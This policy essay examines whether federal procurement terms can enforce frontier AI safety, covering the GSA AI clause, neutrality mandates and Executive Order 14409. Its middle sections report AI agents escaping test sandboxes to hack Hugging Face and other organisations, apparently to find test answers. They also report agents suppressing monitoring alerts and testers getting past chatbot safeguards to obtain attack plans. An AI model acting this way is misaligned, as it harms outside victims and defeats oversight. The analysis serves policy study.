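Google chose in 2018 to leave Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to analyse drone footage. Its role became public that March. Thousands of employees signed a letter asking the company to withdraw, and about a dozen reportedly resigned. In June Google told staff it would not renew the contract when it ran out in 2019. It then published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms.

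The contract was reportedly worth about $9 million, so leaving cost Google little at the time. But in October 2018 Google withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. That was a sacrifice, although Google also admitted it lacked some of the certifications the contract required.

Google returned to Pentagon work within a few years, winning a share of the department's next big cloud contract in December 2022. It removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance from its principles in February 2025, and that December its Gemini became the first model on GenAI.mil. By May 2026 Google had also agreed to do classified work.

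Google's employees forced the withdrawal because they objected to the purpose of the work. Like the Anthropic dispute, this is weak evidence of how a company would respond to a demand for more testing. It does suggest that a developer's refusal may not last. By 2025, Google's AI competitors were winning defence contracts, and refusing such work would have cost Google far more than the $9 million it gave up in 2018.

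The Pentagon continued the programme without Google. Palantir took over much of the work, and Claude reached the military's classified networks through Palantir's Maven Smart System. A developer that leaves over a condition can therefore expect a competitor to replace it, which weakens its threat to leave and limits what leaving achieves.

### Fighting over terms instead of leaving

Tillipman argues that the walk-away objection is wrong about how contractors behave. They lobby, file protests and go to court, but "rarely walk away from the customer". The main example is the review period in Executive Order 14409. Trump was due to sign an earlier version in front of technology executives, but the White House cancelled the ceremony hours beforehand, reportedly after calls from David Sacks, its former AI adviser, and other technology leaders. The order Trump signed twelve days later gave the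 government 30 days of access to a model, down from 90 in the earlier version. Within days, OpenAI promised to take part, and Altman wrote that the order "gets the balance right".

Tillipman notes that industry also narrowed the Pentagon's cybersecurity certification for contractors and slowed its introduction for years, but it did become a contract requirement. Contractors have also sued over the anti-DEI clauses.

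These examples are good evidence that companies bargain, but weaker evidence that frontier developers would stay if the bargaining failed. The order's framework is voluntary, so OpenAI had no contract to give up. Many defence contractors also depend on the Pentagon for most of their income and have no other buyer for products such as missiles, whereas Anthropic gets less than 1% of its revenue from government contracts. How contractors in general behave is a better guide to what SpaceX would do, given its launch business, than to what Anthropic would do.

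If Tillipman is right, the greater danger to a safety condition is that developers will keep their federal business and weaken it. A 90-day review might have given officials time to test for several kinds of risk and check that the developer had fixed any problems they found. With 30 days, officials may have to choose which risks to test for. Developers won the cut from 90 days to 30 before any contract depended on the review, and they would have more reason to press for another cut once a failed test could cost them sales.

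An agency can limit this by deciding in advance what it will not trade away. It might negotiate over the length of a review, for example, but insist on seeing the results of every test. It would also need to be willing to lose the developer. The Pentagon was willing to lose Anthropic, but in June, more than three months later, up to a third of its AI workflows still ran on the company's models.

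## Which frontier AI risks lie outside any government sale?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell to federal agencies, but an agency buys only a finished model or a service built on one. By then the developer has trained and tested the model, and has probably used it for its own work. The developer may also run models it never plans to sell. A contract can regulate any of this activity, but its terms are of little use unless the agency can discover a breach.

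### What conditions reach, from training to sale

| Stage | Product-level condition | Company-level condition | How an agency would learn of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Reaches records of how the developer trained the delivered model | Could require safety checks during every large training run | From the developer's records, an inspection or a whistleblower |
| Internal use before release | Reaches only tests of the model on offer | Could require limits and monitoring for every model in use | The same, since no outside user is there to notice |
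| Automated AI research | Reaches only faults that show up in the delivered model | Could require a person to approve important changes | From internal logs, if they are intact |
| Storage of weights | Reaches the delivered model's weights, wherever the developer keeps them | Could cover all weights | From the developer, or from US intelligence agencies |
| Public release | Cannot delay it | Could require testing or approval first | The release is public, but a skipped test is not |
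| Consumer products | Reaches the shared model but not the consumer version's safeguards | Could require tests of every version | By using the product |
| Release of open weights | No reach, unless an agency buys that model | Could require tests before publication | At once, but too late to recall the weights |
| Sale to the government | Full reach | Adds little | From the agency's own tests and monitoring |

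The largest gap is internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it. Such a model may have access to source code, research computers and the systems that monitor it. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026 over its handling of unreleased models. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) notes that Bonta cited OpenAI's own report, from early October, that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. An agency that had bought ChatGPT would probably have had no contractual right to be told about this, because nothing had gone wrong with the product it bought.

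Automated AI research, in which models write the code and run the experiments behind their successors, is a form of internal deployment whose effects can last longer. A model that weakened a safety test could affect every later model, including one that an agency buys. The agency could catch the damage only if its own tests happened to expose it. A company-level condition could require a person to approve changes to training code and safety tests. The agency would then depend on the developer's logs, and OpenAI's October report is a good reason to ask whether AI agents can tamper with them.

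An agency can easily detect that a developer has published the weights of an untested model, but even if it cancels the contract immediately, people will already have copies. A purchasing condition therefore has to make the developer wait for a test result or an approval before publishing, and courts are more likely to question that requirement than a simple duty to test.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

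In July 2026 OpenAI ran an internal evaluation to measure how well its models could hack. The models got out of their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, apparently to find the answers to the test. OpenAI (2026) identified the models as GPT-5.6 Sol, from the model family that the administration had cleared for a broad launch that month, and a research prototype it never meant to release. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off safeguards that it uses in its products. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) gives California's count of about 700 agents, active over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets.

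OpenAI was a government supplier at the time, but no published contract duty clearly covered the test. OMB's testing and monitoring terms apply to the system an agency buys, so they would have covered any copy of GPT-5.6 in government use, with its safeguards on. Testing that copy harder would not have helped much, because OpenAI's production guardrails would have detected the activity as unsafe, according to its later technical report. A delivered model could therefore pass an agency's test while the same model, running without guardrails in the laboratory, broke into another company.

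GSA's new AI clause took effect on October 19, according to *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026). That was too late, but an earlier start would have made little difference. The government-contracts news service PubK reported that the revised draft applied when a language model processed government data, so its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents would not have covered a test that involved no such data. Executive Order 14409 sets up a voluntary scheme that offers officials early access to models heading for release, and the prototype was not heading for release.

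Some buyers may start asking for stronger contract terms. *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules*, by the government contracts team at the law firm Spencer Fane, advises customers to demand notice when a model escapes a test environment. It also recommends a warranty that the models they use have not shown uncontrolled behaviour in testing. An agency with that warranty could have acted over GPT-5.6 but not over the prototype, because the warranty covers only models the agency uses.

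The White House accord of September 2026 fits the case better, because it calls for controls on unintended access to other systems during training as well as deployment. If a contract had included that term before July, it would have covered both models, but somebody would still have had to check the controls. California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public of constant oversight, and then ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had already got out.

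It is also unclear who would have told the agency. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion but did not know whose model was responsible until OpenAI came forward, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). In July OpenAI wrote that its own security team had discovered the activity, but according to Bonta's complaint, OpenAI claims that it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. If the complaint is right, a contractual duty to report incidents would have had no effect until Hugging Face detected the intrusion.

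### Tests that reached real systems at other developers

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models under test had entered other organisations' systems. An outside partner had built the test environments, which were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Neither company had noticed, nor had the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by July 30.

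In August Anthropic found a fourth case, from January, which its first search of about 141,000 test runs had missed. It then scanned roughly 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. Meta and Google have had similar incidents, reported in CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

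The January case is the hardest to cover with a reporting clause, because a 72-hour deadline normally starts when the developer discovers the problem, and Anthropic took about seven months to discover this one. A duty to prevent such incidents would be more useful to an agency. The agency could require the developer to confirm, before each test of hacking ability, that the model cannot reach real systems, and to monitor the test while it runs. Anthropic lists both steps among those that might have prevented its first three incidents or revealed the problem sooner.

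The type of monitoring matters too. When Anthropic tried its new monitors on these incidents, the ones that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards missed the incident that worried Anthropic most, because the reasoning led it to treat the targets as simulated. The clause should specify steps like these rather than promise perfect containment, which a developer could not honestly certify. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that developers can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments.

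A product-level condition could cover much of this. Three of the four incidents involved versions of Anthropic's commercial models, in tests of a kind the company regularly runs before release. A contract that requires a test before delivery can reasonably set rules for running that test safely. The fourth incident involved a research model that Anthropic does not plan to release, so only a company-level condition would have covered it, as with OpenAI's prototype.

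Without such rules, purchasing conditions could make the problem worse, because supporters mostly want more testing of dangerous abilities, and these break-ins happened during that kind of testing, with product safeguards off. Having a government body run the tests does not remove the danger. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported from its own testing, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet. The model had internet access by design in that test.

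An agency relying on the developer's ordinary safety audit would have had no warning either, because Anthropic's audits before release did not reveal how recklessly its models would pursue a task in these conditions. The company has since added tests for this behaviour, but it expects that other gaps remain.

### Attack plans from public chatbots

In November 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, released the results of covert tests on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that each chatbot produced a feasible attack plan in less than 12 hours. Safeguards reacted in every case, but GAO's testers got past them with common techniques. GAO then checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. The chatbots assembled existing information within hours instead of weeks or months.

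GAO's tests show that safeguards on all four chatbots could fail against a patient user. One plan per chatbot is too little evidence to rank the companies, and newer models may do better than those GAO tested in spring.

OMB's terms and GSA's draft do not cover what a member of the public can get from a consumer chatbot, even though all four developers offered their chatbots to civilian agencies at nominal prices in 2025. The benchmark under Executive Order 14409 measures only cyber capabilities. The review that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed in May would have come closest to covering these risks. Its list includes explosives, but the review could still miss an attack plan that used no listed weapon.

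A product-level condition might still have helped the public by accident. If the government's product and the public chatbot shared an underlying model, an agency that repeated what GAO tried would probably have found the same weakness. The developer could then repair the shared model, which would protect everybody. Or it could add a filter to the government's version and leave the public chatbot alone. The agency would have little reason to object, since it would have the safe product it paid for.

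An agency can find this sort of fault without any special rights. GAO needed no access to the developers' offices or records, and other agencies could repeat its tests on the public products. But unless the developer has accepted a company-level condition, the agency can only cancel its own subscription.

### How much company-level conditions could add

Supporters of the purchasing route can reply that most of these gaps come from how officials drafted the terms. Since the leading American developers sell to the government, contracts could require each one to contain every dangerous test, monitor every internal model and protect all its weights. Such terms would cover nearly all the conduct described here. Five of those developers, along with Nvidia, have already accepted much of this in principle by signing the accord.

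The reply is right about coverage, but it leaves the agency with a list of promises about a laboratory that it cannot see into. After the Hugging Face break-in, three outside researchers worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days and published their findings as Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They had OpenAI's cooperation, and their report was subject to some redaction. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an independent evaluation group. According to The Decoder, METR says that a thorough investigation would require much more:

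- the ability to run all the models involved and reproduce the behaviour
- complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct the incident
- interviews with staff
- automated searches of the training data

An agency could negotiate for all of this, and Anthropic has agreed to give METR broad access for at least eight weeks. But a developer that volunteers access after an incident may be much less willing to promise it in advance to every agency that buys a subscription.

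California Attorney General Rob Bonta could demand OpenAI's records without buying anything from the company. California announced an investigation in September and served a subpoena on September 30. By mid-November, OpenAI had acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, compared with 27 it had disclosed publicly, according to Xinhua's report on the complaint. A coalition of 15 states has also demanded transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, although the 14 or so states other than California have no larger role as the company's customers.

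A subpoena has limits too. Bonta complains that OpenAI answered one mostly with published material and redacted messages. An attorney general who gets a poor answer can ask a judge to order a better one, but a contracting officer has only the access rights in the contract and the threat of ending it.

The penalties are harder to compare. Triple damages under the False Claims Act could be a large sum on a $100 million contract, but on a $1 subscription they would be $3, plus a penalty for each false claim. Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, the total would be $400,000, or about four minutes of OpenAI's sales at its September rate. A court might use another count, for instance the number of people misled, and reach a far larger total.

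For this reason, the court order Bonta wants is probably more important than the fines. It would require OpenAI to stop the practices the court found unlawful, in its laboratory as well as in its products.

In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) calls on Congress to authorize government-set standards, penalties, independent checks and a defined procedure for pausing a model's deployment. ARI argues that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks.

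A statute could also miss internal deployment if its duties began only at release. The pause power ARI proposes applies to deployment, but its proposed independent checks would also cover a laboratory's general safety practices. After the Hugging Face break-in, Representative Suhas Subramanyam sought to add language on containing models to the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Congress would face the same drafting choice as an agency, but its choice would bind companies that had not agreed to it.

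### Victims outside the contract

Hugging Face was not a party to OpenAI's federal contracts, so it would have gained little from a clause that OpenAI had broken. Courts generally let an outsider enforce a government contract only if the parties clearly intended to give the outsider that right. In *Astra USA v. Santa Clara County* (2011), a county that ran health facilities tried to enforce drug makers' agreements with the federal government to limit the prices they charged such facilities. The Supreme Court ruled against the county, even though its facilities had allegedly been overcharged, because Congress had left enforcement to the federal government. A person injured in an attack planned with a chatbot would usually have an even weaker claim under the developer's federal contract.

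An agency that recovers its own losses has no duty to share the money with a victim. Spencer Fane advises customers to make vendors cover losses when a model harms third parties, which protects the customer if the victim sues but gives the victim no new claim. An agency could go further and require the developer to compensate anyone whose systems its models enter. Developers would resist accepting unlimited liability to strangers for a contract of fixed value, and the agency would have to use its bargaining power to benefit somebody else.

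Victims can still sue under ordinary law. Hugging Face could sue OpenAI for negligence whether or not OpenAI had a federal contract. Federal anti-hacking law also lets victims sue, but it generally requires intentional access, and OpenAI did not tell its models to attack Hugging Face.

A statute can create a specific right to compensation, or let a public official act for everyone affected. Bonta's suit does the second, under general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance that California passed long before frontier AI existed. The victims may not receive much money from it, because penalties go to public funds and restitution returns what the company improperly obtained, not what Hugging Face spent repairing the damage. Hugging Face and everyone else with a computer online would benefit mainly from an order that made another break-in less likely.

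Victims cannot seek compensation for an intrusion they do not know about. The organisations in Anthropic's July disclosure learned of the intrusions because Anthropic looked for them and told the victims. Spencer Fane points out that neither Executive Order 14409 nor the terms on which Fable 5 returned require a developer to notify even its customers. State laws already require companies to tell people when a breach exposes their personal information, and a legislature could write a similar duty for intrusions by AI agents. A purchasing condition could impose that duty on sellers at little cost, but if a developer kept quiet, the victim could not enforce the clause and the agency might never learn of the violation.

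## Can purchasing conditions be turned to unrelated political aims?

An agency that can require a developer to test its model for biological weapons risks can also require the model to be politically "neutral", and can back either demand with the same penalties. The Trump administration has already made political neutrality a condition of sale. In March 2026, GSA proposed a clause that would have overridden some of the safety rules vendors set for their own products, but dropped that part before the clause took effect.

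### From the "woke AI" order to an Energy Department contract

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". Under the order, agencies may buy a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, only if it follows two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires the model to answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and scientific inquiry first, and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, bars the model from slanting its answers towards "ideological dogmas". Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

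Most buyers would want a truthful model anyway, but neutrality is much harder to judge. Suppose a user asks why white families in America have more wealth on average than Black families, and the model mentions decades of housing discrimination. An official might call that answer dogma even though many historians would consider it accurate.

On December 11, 2025, OMB told agencies in memorandum M-26-04 to put both principles into every new solicitation and order for a language model. The Department of Energy, for example, gave its contracting officers a ready-made clause in its letter of May 8, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), and told them to start using it immediately. It also told them to add the clause to existing contracts where practicable, at the latest when extending them.

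Under the clause, a contractor must ensure that its system does not promote or disadvantage any party, ideology or viewpoint unless a user requests a particular perspective. The contractor must also test it for bias, with methods such as prompt pairs. A tester might ask for a poem praising a Democratic politician, then one praising a Republican, and compare the results. If the department finds systematic bias, the contractor must fix it at no extra charge.

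A contractor that breaks the clause first gets written notice and time to correct the problem. If it fails to do so, the department can withhold payment, suspend parts of the system, record the failure in the contractor's performance evaluation or terminate the contract. The department also made compliance "material" to eligibility and payment, which matters because the False Claims Act generally applies only to false statements that are material to payment. About eight months earlier, the department's *Implementation of Executive Order 14173* (Department of Energy, 2025) had likewise made compliance with anti-discrimination law material to payment, citing the Act's definition. The Supreme Court held in 2016 that labeling a requirement material does not settle whether it is, but the label gives the government a useful argument.

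Subcontractors at every tier must also accept the clause. In their versions, the contractor's representatives replace the government's contracting officer, so each company polices the neutrality of the one below it. A developer that only licenses its model to a contractor might argue that it is not a subcontractor. The department partly allowed for this by requiring a contractor that builds on another company's model to explain, on request, how it has modified the model and how the changes might affect bias or risk.

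The letter excludes much of the department's work. It does not apply to the management and operating contracts under which companies and universities run most of the national laboratories, or to AI inside national security systems. Common products in which AI is a minor element, such as Microsoft Office, may also be exempt.

The same clause contains terms that a safety advocate would want. The contractor must document known risks, give advance notice of important changes to its safety policies, and describe on request the adversarial tests it ran before release. But the department wrote the clause, which is about unbiased AI, to carry out the "woke AI" order. If a later president revoked the order and agencies dropped the clause, they would lose the safety terms too.

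### GSA's draft of March 2026

GSA's clause, numbered 552.239-7001, could affect far more purchases than one department's letter, because many agencies buy through GSA. According to Holland & Knight (2026), GSA circulated a first version in January 2026. GSA released a much fuller draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on March 6, a week after Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology.

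Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) presents that dispute as background to the draft, and the draft's terms on lawful use closely resemble the term Anthropic had refused. But GSA had announced in January that it was planning AI terms, and it dated the March draft "FEB 2026", so it probably did not write the whole clause in response to the dispute.

The draft gave the government a licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". It also provided that the system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" on the basis of the vendor's discretionary policies. GSA added that vendors would not have to retrain the model or alter its weights.

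This exception narrowed the ban on refusals. A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, or it can add separate filters and usage rules. The vendor could probably have kept the trained refusals, but it would have had to remove a filter that blocked lawful work because of the vendor's own policy.

A filter that blocks detailed questions about making a virus more dangerous is a discretionary policy if no law requires it. A government biodefence laboratory could lawfully ask such questions and might have good reason to want the filter off. But the draft did not distinguish that laboratory from an office that uses the model to write letters. A filter also can't reliably tell a researcher from an employee planning a crime, so a vendor would have found it hard to unblock the researcher while still blocking the employee.

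The neutrality terms required vendors to make "commercial efforts" to follow the Unbiased AI Principles, and GSA named diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of dogma. A vendor that lost its contract for breaching these principles would have had to pay the reasonable costs of shutting down its system. GSA did not require this payment for a safety failure, so a vendor whose model was biased could have owed more than one whose model helped somebody build a weapon.

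The draft would also have banned foreign AI, including any component that a non-US entity developed or controlled. On request, the vendor would have had to ensure that its system implemented, as far as possible, any AI directive that OMB issued during the contract. A developer that signed in 2026 might therefore have had to comply in 2028 with a policy written after it signed.

### Two rounds of comments

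GSA extended the deadline for comments on the draft to April 3. It told vendors that it would consider their comments but would not formally respond (GSA, 2026). On June 17 it published a revised draft, which lawyers at Jenner & Block compared with the original (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*).

GSA had removed the lawful-use licence and the ban on refusals. The government could now use only the commercially available features it needed for the contract. Vendors had to use American models as much as possible, but GSA no longer banned every foreign component. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists further concessions, including notice and a chance to fix a fault before termination for cause.

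Neutrality was the exception, because vendors now had to "ensure" that their models followed the principles, while the March draft had asked only for commercial efforts. GSA no longer named diversity, equity and inclusion, but it kept the general ban on ideological dogma and listed the ways a vendor might introduce such dogma, from the choice of training data to the standing instructions a developer gives a model.

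GSA held a public listening session on July 14 and had received more than 75 written comments by the August deadline, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule completely. A trade group, the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, wrote that contractors generally cannot "guarantee model neutrality" when they only operate a model somebody else built. Nvidia objected that the publisher of an open model might never see government data and could not meet the duties the clause would pass down to it. Some companies warned that they might have to look for government work outside GSA.

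GSA announced the final version as a class deviation on September 28 (Covington, 2026). Contracting officers could use it immediately, and it took effect on October 19. Vendors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have their models prioritize accuracy and objectivity and acknowledge uncertainty. GSA dropped the ban on "partisan or ideological judgments" (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*).

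| | March 6 draft | June 17 draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to follow the principles; names diversity, equity and inclusion as a dogma | Vendors must "ensure" compliance; the named example is gone | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity; vendors must still supply related test methods on request |
| Refusals | None based on the vendor's discretionary policies; any lawful use | Ban and lawful-use licence both removed | No reported return of either |
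| Safety | Notice within seven days of a change that weakens guardrails; government may test | Similar notice; same right to test | Similar notice; same right to test; government may suspend use at any time |
| Scope | AI that a vendor supplies or uses under GSA's main standing contracts | Language models that process government data under any GSA contract, except where AI is incidental | Language models that the government is buying, including AI document tools; vendors' internal tools mostly excluded |
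| Foreign AI | Banned, including components | Vendors must use American models as much as possible | Vendors need not pass foreign-control terms down to fully open models |

### What the final clause requires on safety

A vendor must tell the government within seven calendar days about any change that materially weakens a model's safety guardrails. The government may run its own automated tests for safety, bias and truthfulness. Both terms were already in the March draft, the version that targeted vendors' refusals, and they are the main safety provisions that survived.

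Suppose an update makes a model more willing to explain how to culture a dangerous virus. A vendor that notices the change must report it, and the agency can stop using the model. But the clause sets no minimum standard for guardrails, so a vendor whose guardrails were weak from the start has nothing to report. Under the March wording, the seven days ran from when the vendor identified the change, so an agency could use the weakened model for a week before hearing about it, or for much longer if the vendor didn't notice.

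The testing right is similarly limited, because no agency has to use it, and one without capable evaluators probably won't. Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) notes that the clause overrides a vendor's conflicting terms of service, which should help safety testers. For example, a vendor that forbade users to probe its model's safeguards could not use that rule to stop an agency's test.

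The June draft let the government suspend a model "until performance issues are satisfactorily addressed". The final text lets it suspend use "at any time". Officials no longer have to argue that a problem counts as a performance issue, which makes it easier to suspend a model for giving dangerous advice, but also for giving answers about an election that they dislike.

### The pressure on vendors' safeguards

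The March draft is strong evidence that officials can use purchasing terms against safeguards. However, GSA withdrew the ban on refusals before putting the clause into contracts, so no vendor had to remove a filter because of it. The ban also did not clearly serve an unrelated political aim, since any customer might object to a product that refuses lawful work, and the D.C. Circuit majority treated a similar worry about Claude as reasonable. The neutrality terms are the better example of purchasing conditions turned to political aims, because they concern the opinions a model expresses.

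Neutrality terms can put pressure on safeguards even without banning refusals. Pullin and colleagues told contractors that the June draft had significant implications for models with built-in safety policies, and advised them to record cases where a model declined a government-relevant question. If a model refuses to write false claims about one party's candidate but a flaw in its filter lets through a similar request about the other party's, a tester could reasonably call this bias. The vendor could fix it by refusing both requests or by answering both. Refusing both is safer, but a neutrality clause gives the vendor no reason to choose that option.

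Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, accepts that the government should test models for bias. But Will (2026) reports in *‘Hallelujah’* that McSherry objects to the final text's reference to "unsolicited ideological content" because people could interpret it in very different ways. An agency might decide that a view is ideological and refuse to work with a company whose model expresses it.

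Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology thinks the final version of the clause leaves "a little bit of room" for an official to coerce a vendor. Even the duty to prioritize accuracy and objectivity could serve a political agenda if an administration interpreted it broadly enough. But Anex-Ries also calls the clause a significant improvement, with "less opportunity for political weaponization" than the earlier drafts. Tillipman responded "Hallelujah" to the removal of most of the neutrality language, but points out that GSA's options are limited while Trump's order remains in force.

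Conditions can also accumulate. The Energy Department took its "material to payment" wording from anti-discrimination law and applied it to AI within about eight months. An April memo from GSA (2026) allows the agency's class deviations to add any language that an executive order or OMB memorandum requires. According to a supplement from GSA (2026), the agency used deviations to put Trump's March 2026 order on contractors' DEI activities into its contracts. A company that already depends on federal sales may find each addition too small to justify leaving, even if it would have refused all of them together at the start.

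Supporters of the purchasing route want safety conditions to spread this way, but they cannot prevent others from using the same method for other aims. If they persuade agencies to build a standard AI certification with regular tests and fraud penalties, a later White House can add its own requirement far more easily than it could have built the system itself.

### What the comments achieved

GSA took 206 days to get from the March draft to the final text, and outsiders influenced the result. For example, GSA's definition of sensitive information about how the government uses AI follows a test that Tillipman had proposed at the July session.

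The order of events is less reassuring. After the first round of comments, GSA removed the ban on refusals but tightened the neutrality duty. If it had stopped there, vendors would now have to "ensure" neutrality. GSA removed most of that language only after a second round, which it was not obliged to hold. In the June notice, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), GSA said it was gathering feedback before deciding whether to use a deviation, formal rulemaking or both.

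The Energy Department's clause took effect on the date of the letter and has no expiry date. A company that sells the same model to both agencies may therefore have to make "reasonable efforts" towards objectivity for GSA and supply the Energy Department with a model that favours no viewpoint by default.

Civil liberties groups and industry both wanted the neutrality terms removed, but for different reasons. The companies mostly objected to duties that were costly or impossible to meet, and they also won concessions on those. The final clause applies to subcontractors only if they handle government data, and it caps what a vendor owes for shutting down its system at 25% of the affected order. PSC (2026), a contractors' trade group, had welcomed the narrower June draft and asked for further clarification, a phased timetable and lighter compliance burdens.

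A demanding safety condition would meet the same opposition. A contractor that can't guarantee that someone else's model is neutral can't guarantee that it's safe either, and might well get that duty reduced to "reasonable efforts" too. The seven-day notice and the testing right are probably atypical safety duties because they cost vendors little. In this case, the comment process removed political terms because they were also bad for business. It would be much less likely to remove a political term that suited the largest vendors, such as a preference for American models that kept out cheaper foreign ones.

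The order's full timeline is also a more realistic guide to speed than the final step alone. OMB took 141 days to write its guidance after Trump signed the order, and the Energy Department took another 148 days to turn that guidance into a clause. GSA's version took effect almost 15 months after the order. This is still faster than most legislation, but a safety condition might take longer because officials would also have to agree on technical tests.

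### Whether regulators would be less political

Defenders of purchasing conditions can reply that laws and regulators are also open to political abuse. In 2026, for example, Fable 5 was taken off the market by export controls, which are a regulatory power. A licensing agency with authority over every frontier model could do more damage than any single buyer to a company the White House disliked. Congress can also write political terms into law, as it did with the policy on prostitution that the Supreme Court struck down in 2013.

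A political term may also last longer in a statute than in a purchasing condition. GSA could drop its ban on refusals after one round of comments, whereas Congress would have had to pass another law to remove a statutory ban. People who expect officials to make mistakes therefore have some reason to prefer purchasing conditions, which officials can correct more quickly.

On political opinions, though, the Constitution probably limits a regulator more than a buyer. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media, the Supreme Court wrote that the government may not interfere with private speech to impose its own idea of ideological balance. Courts have not settled how this applies to AI models, but a law requiring every chatbot to be politically neutral would face a serious challenge. An agency that specifies a neutral chatbot for its own staff can argue it is merely describing the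 product it wants. If the developer then changes its public model to avoid the expense of maintaining two versions, the government has influenced public speech without passing a law that anyone could challenge.

A court can strike down an agency's rule if the reasons for it are arbitrary, while a president can order a purchasing policy without answering public comments. Regulators can still act suddenly under emergency or national security powers, so a statute protects companies from political misuse only if Congress limits those powers and lets companies appeal.

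### Published criteria, recusal and outside reviewers

Publishing the criteria would have the most immediate effect, because it lets people object before a term applies. GSA published its March draft in full, and critics could point to the exact sentences on refusals and neutrality. But publication does little if the criteria are vague. A useful criterion is one that two evaluators with opposite politics would apply the same way. They could probably agree on whether a model gave a novice the missing steps for making a nerve agent, but would be much less likely to agree on what counts as ideological dogma.

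The test questions are a harder problem, because publishing them would spoil the tests. The June draft let GSA keep its benchmarks secret unless it cited bias as the reason for acting against a vendor. A safety clause could copy this compromise. The agency would publish what it measures and what result counts as failure, but keep the questions confidential unless it proposed to suspend a developer. It would then have to show that developer the questions and replace them afterward.

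Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that reviewers recuse themselves while their agency is in a dispute with the developer. This would help against retaliation, but it would not have prevented GSA's ban on refusals, which applied to every vendor. Recusal could also remove the best reviewers. Under a strict version of the rule, the NSA could not assess Anthropic's models while the Pentagon is in litigation with the company. A workable rule would need to name a substitute in advance and prevent developers from removing an unwelcome reviewer by suing it.

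Outside reviewers, such as accredited laboratories or federally funded research centres, would make it harder for an official to invent a safety failure. But officials could still choose political criteria, such as ideological neutrality, and the reviewers would assess models against them. The final GSA clause also lets the government suspend a model at any time, so an agency could ignore a favourable review. For the review to constrain the agency, the contract would have to allow suspension on safety grounds only after an independent finding, with a short exception for emergencies.

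Agencies could also put safety duties in a separate clause, with a stated purpose and definitions that do not depend on the "woke AI" order. A later administration could then drop the neutrality terms without losing the duty to give notice of weakened guardrails, and a court that struck down the neutrality terms would have no reason to examine the safety ones. Separation would also make political additions easier to spot, because an official adding one to the safety clause would have to explain how it related to safety. But a president could undo the separation with another order unless Congress wrote it into law.

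## Can an agency that wants the most capable models also demand caution?

Even an agency with no political agenda may hesitate to impose a strict safety condition, because it wants the model. Its staff might have to wait longer for a new version, or get one that refuses some of their requests. Meanwhile, many of the people the condition protects have nothing to do with the agency. This conflict is sharpest at the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, whose leaders have ordered them to adopt frontier models quickly.

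### Who pays for caution and who benefits

Suppose an agency is deciding whether to hold back a new model for a month of extra safety tests. Let D be the cost of the delay to the agency's work, H the harm that a serious accident or attack would do to everyone, and p the amount by which the tests reduce its probability. For the country as a whole, the tests are worth running if

p × H > D

Now let s be the share of the harm that would fall on the agency itself. An agency that considers only its own interests will run the tests only if

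p × s × H > D

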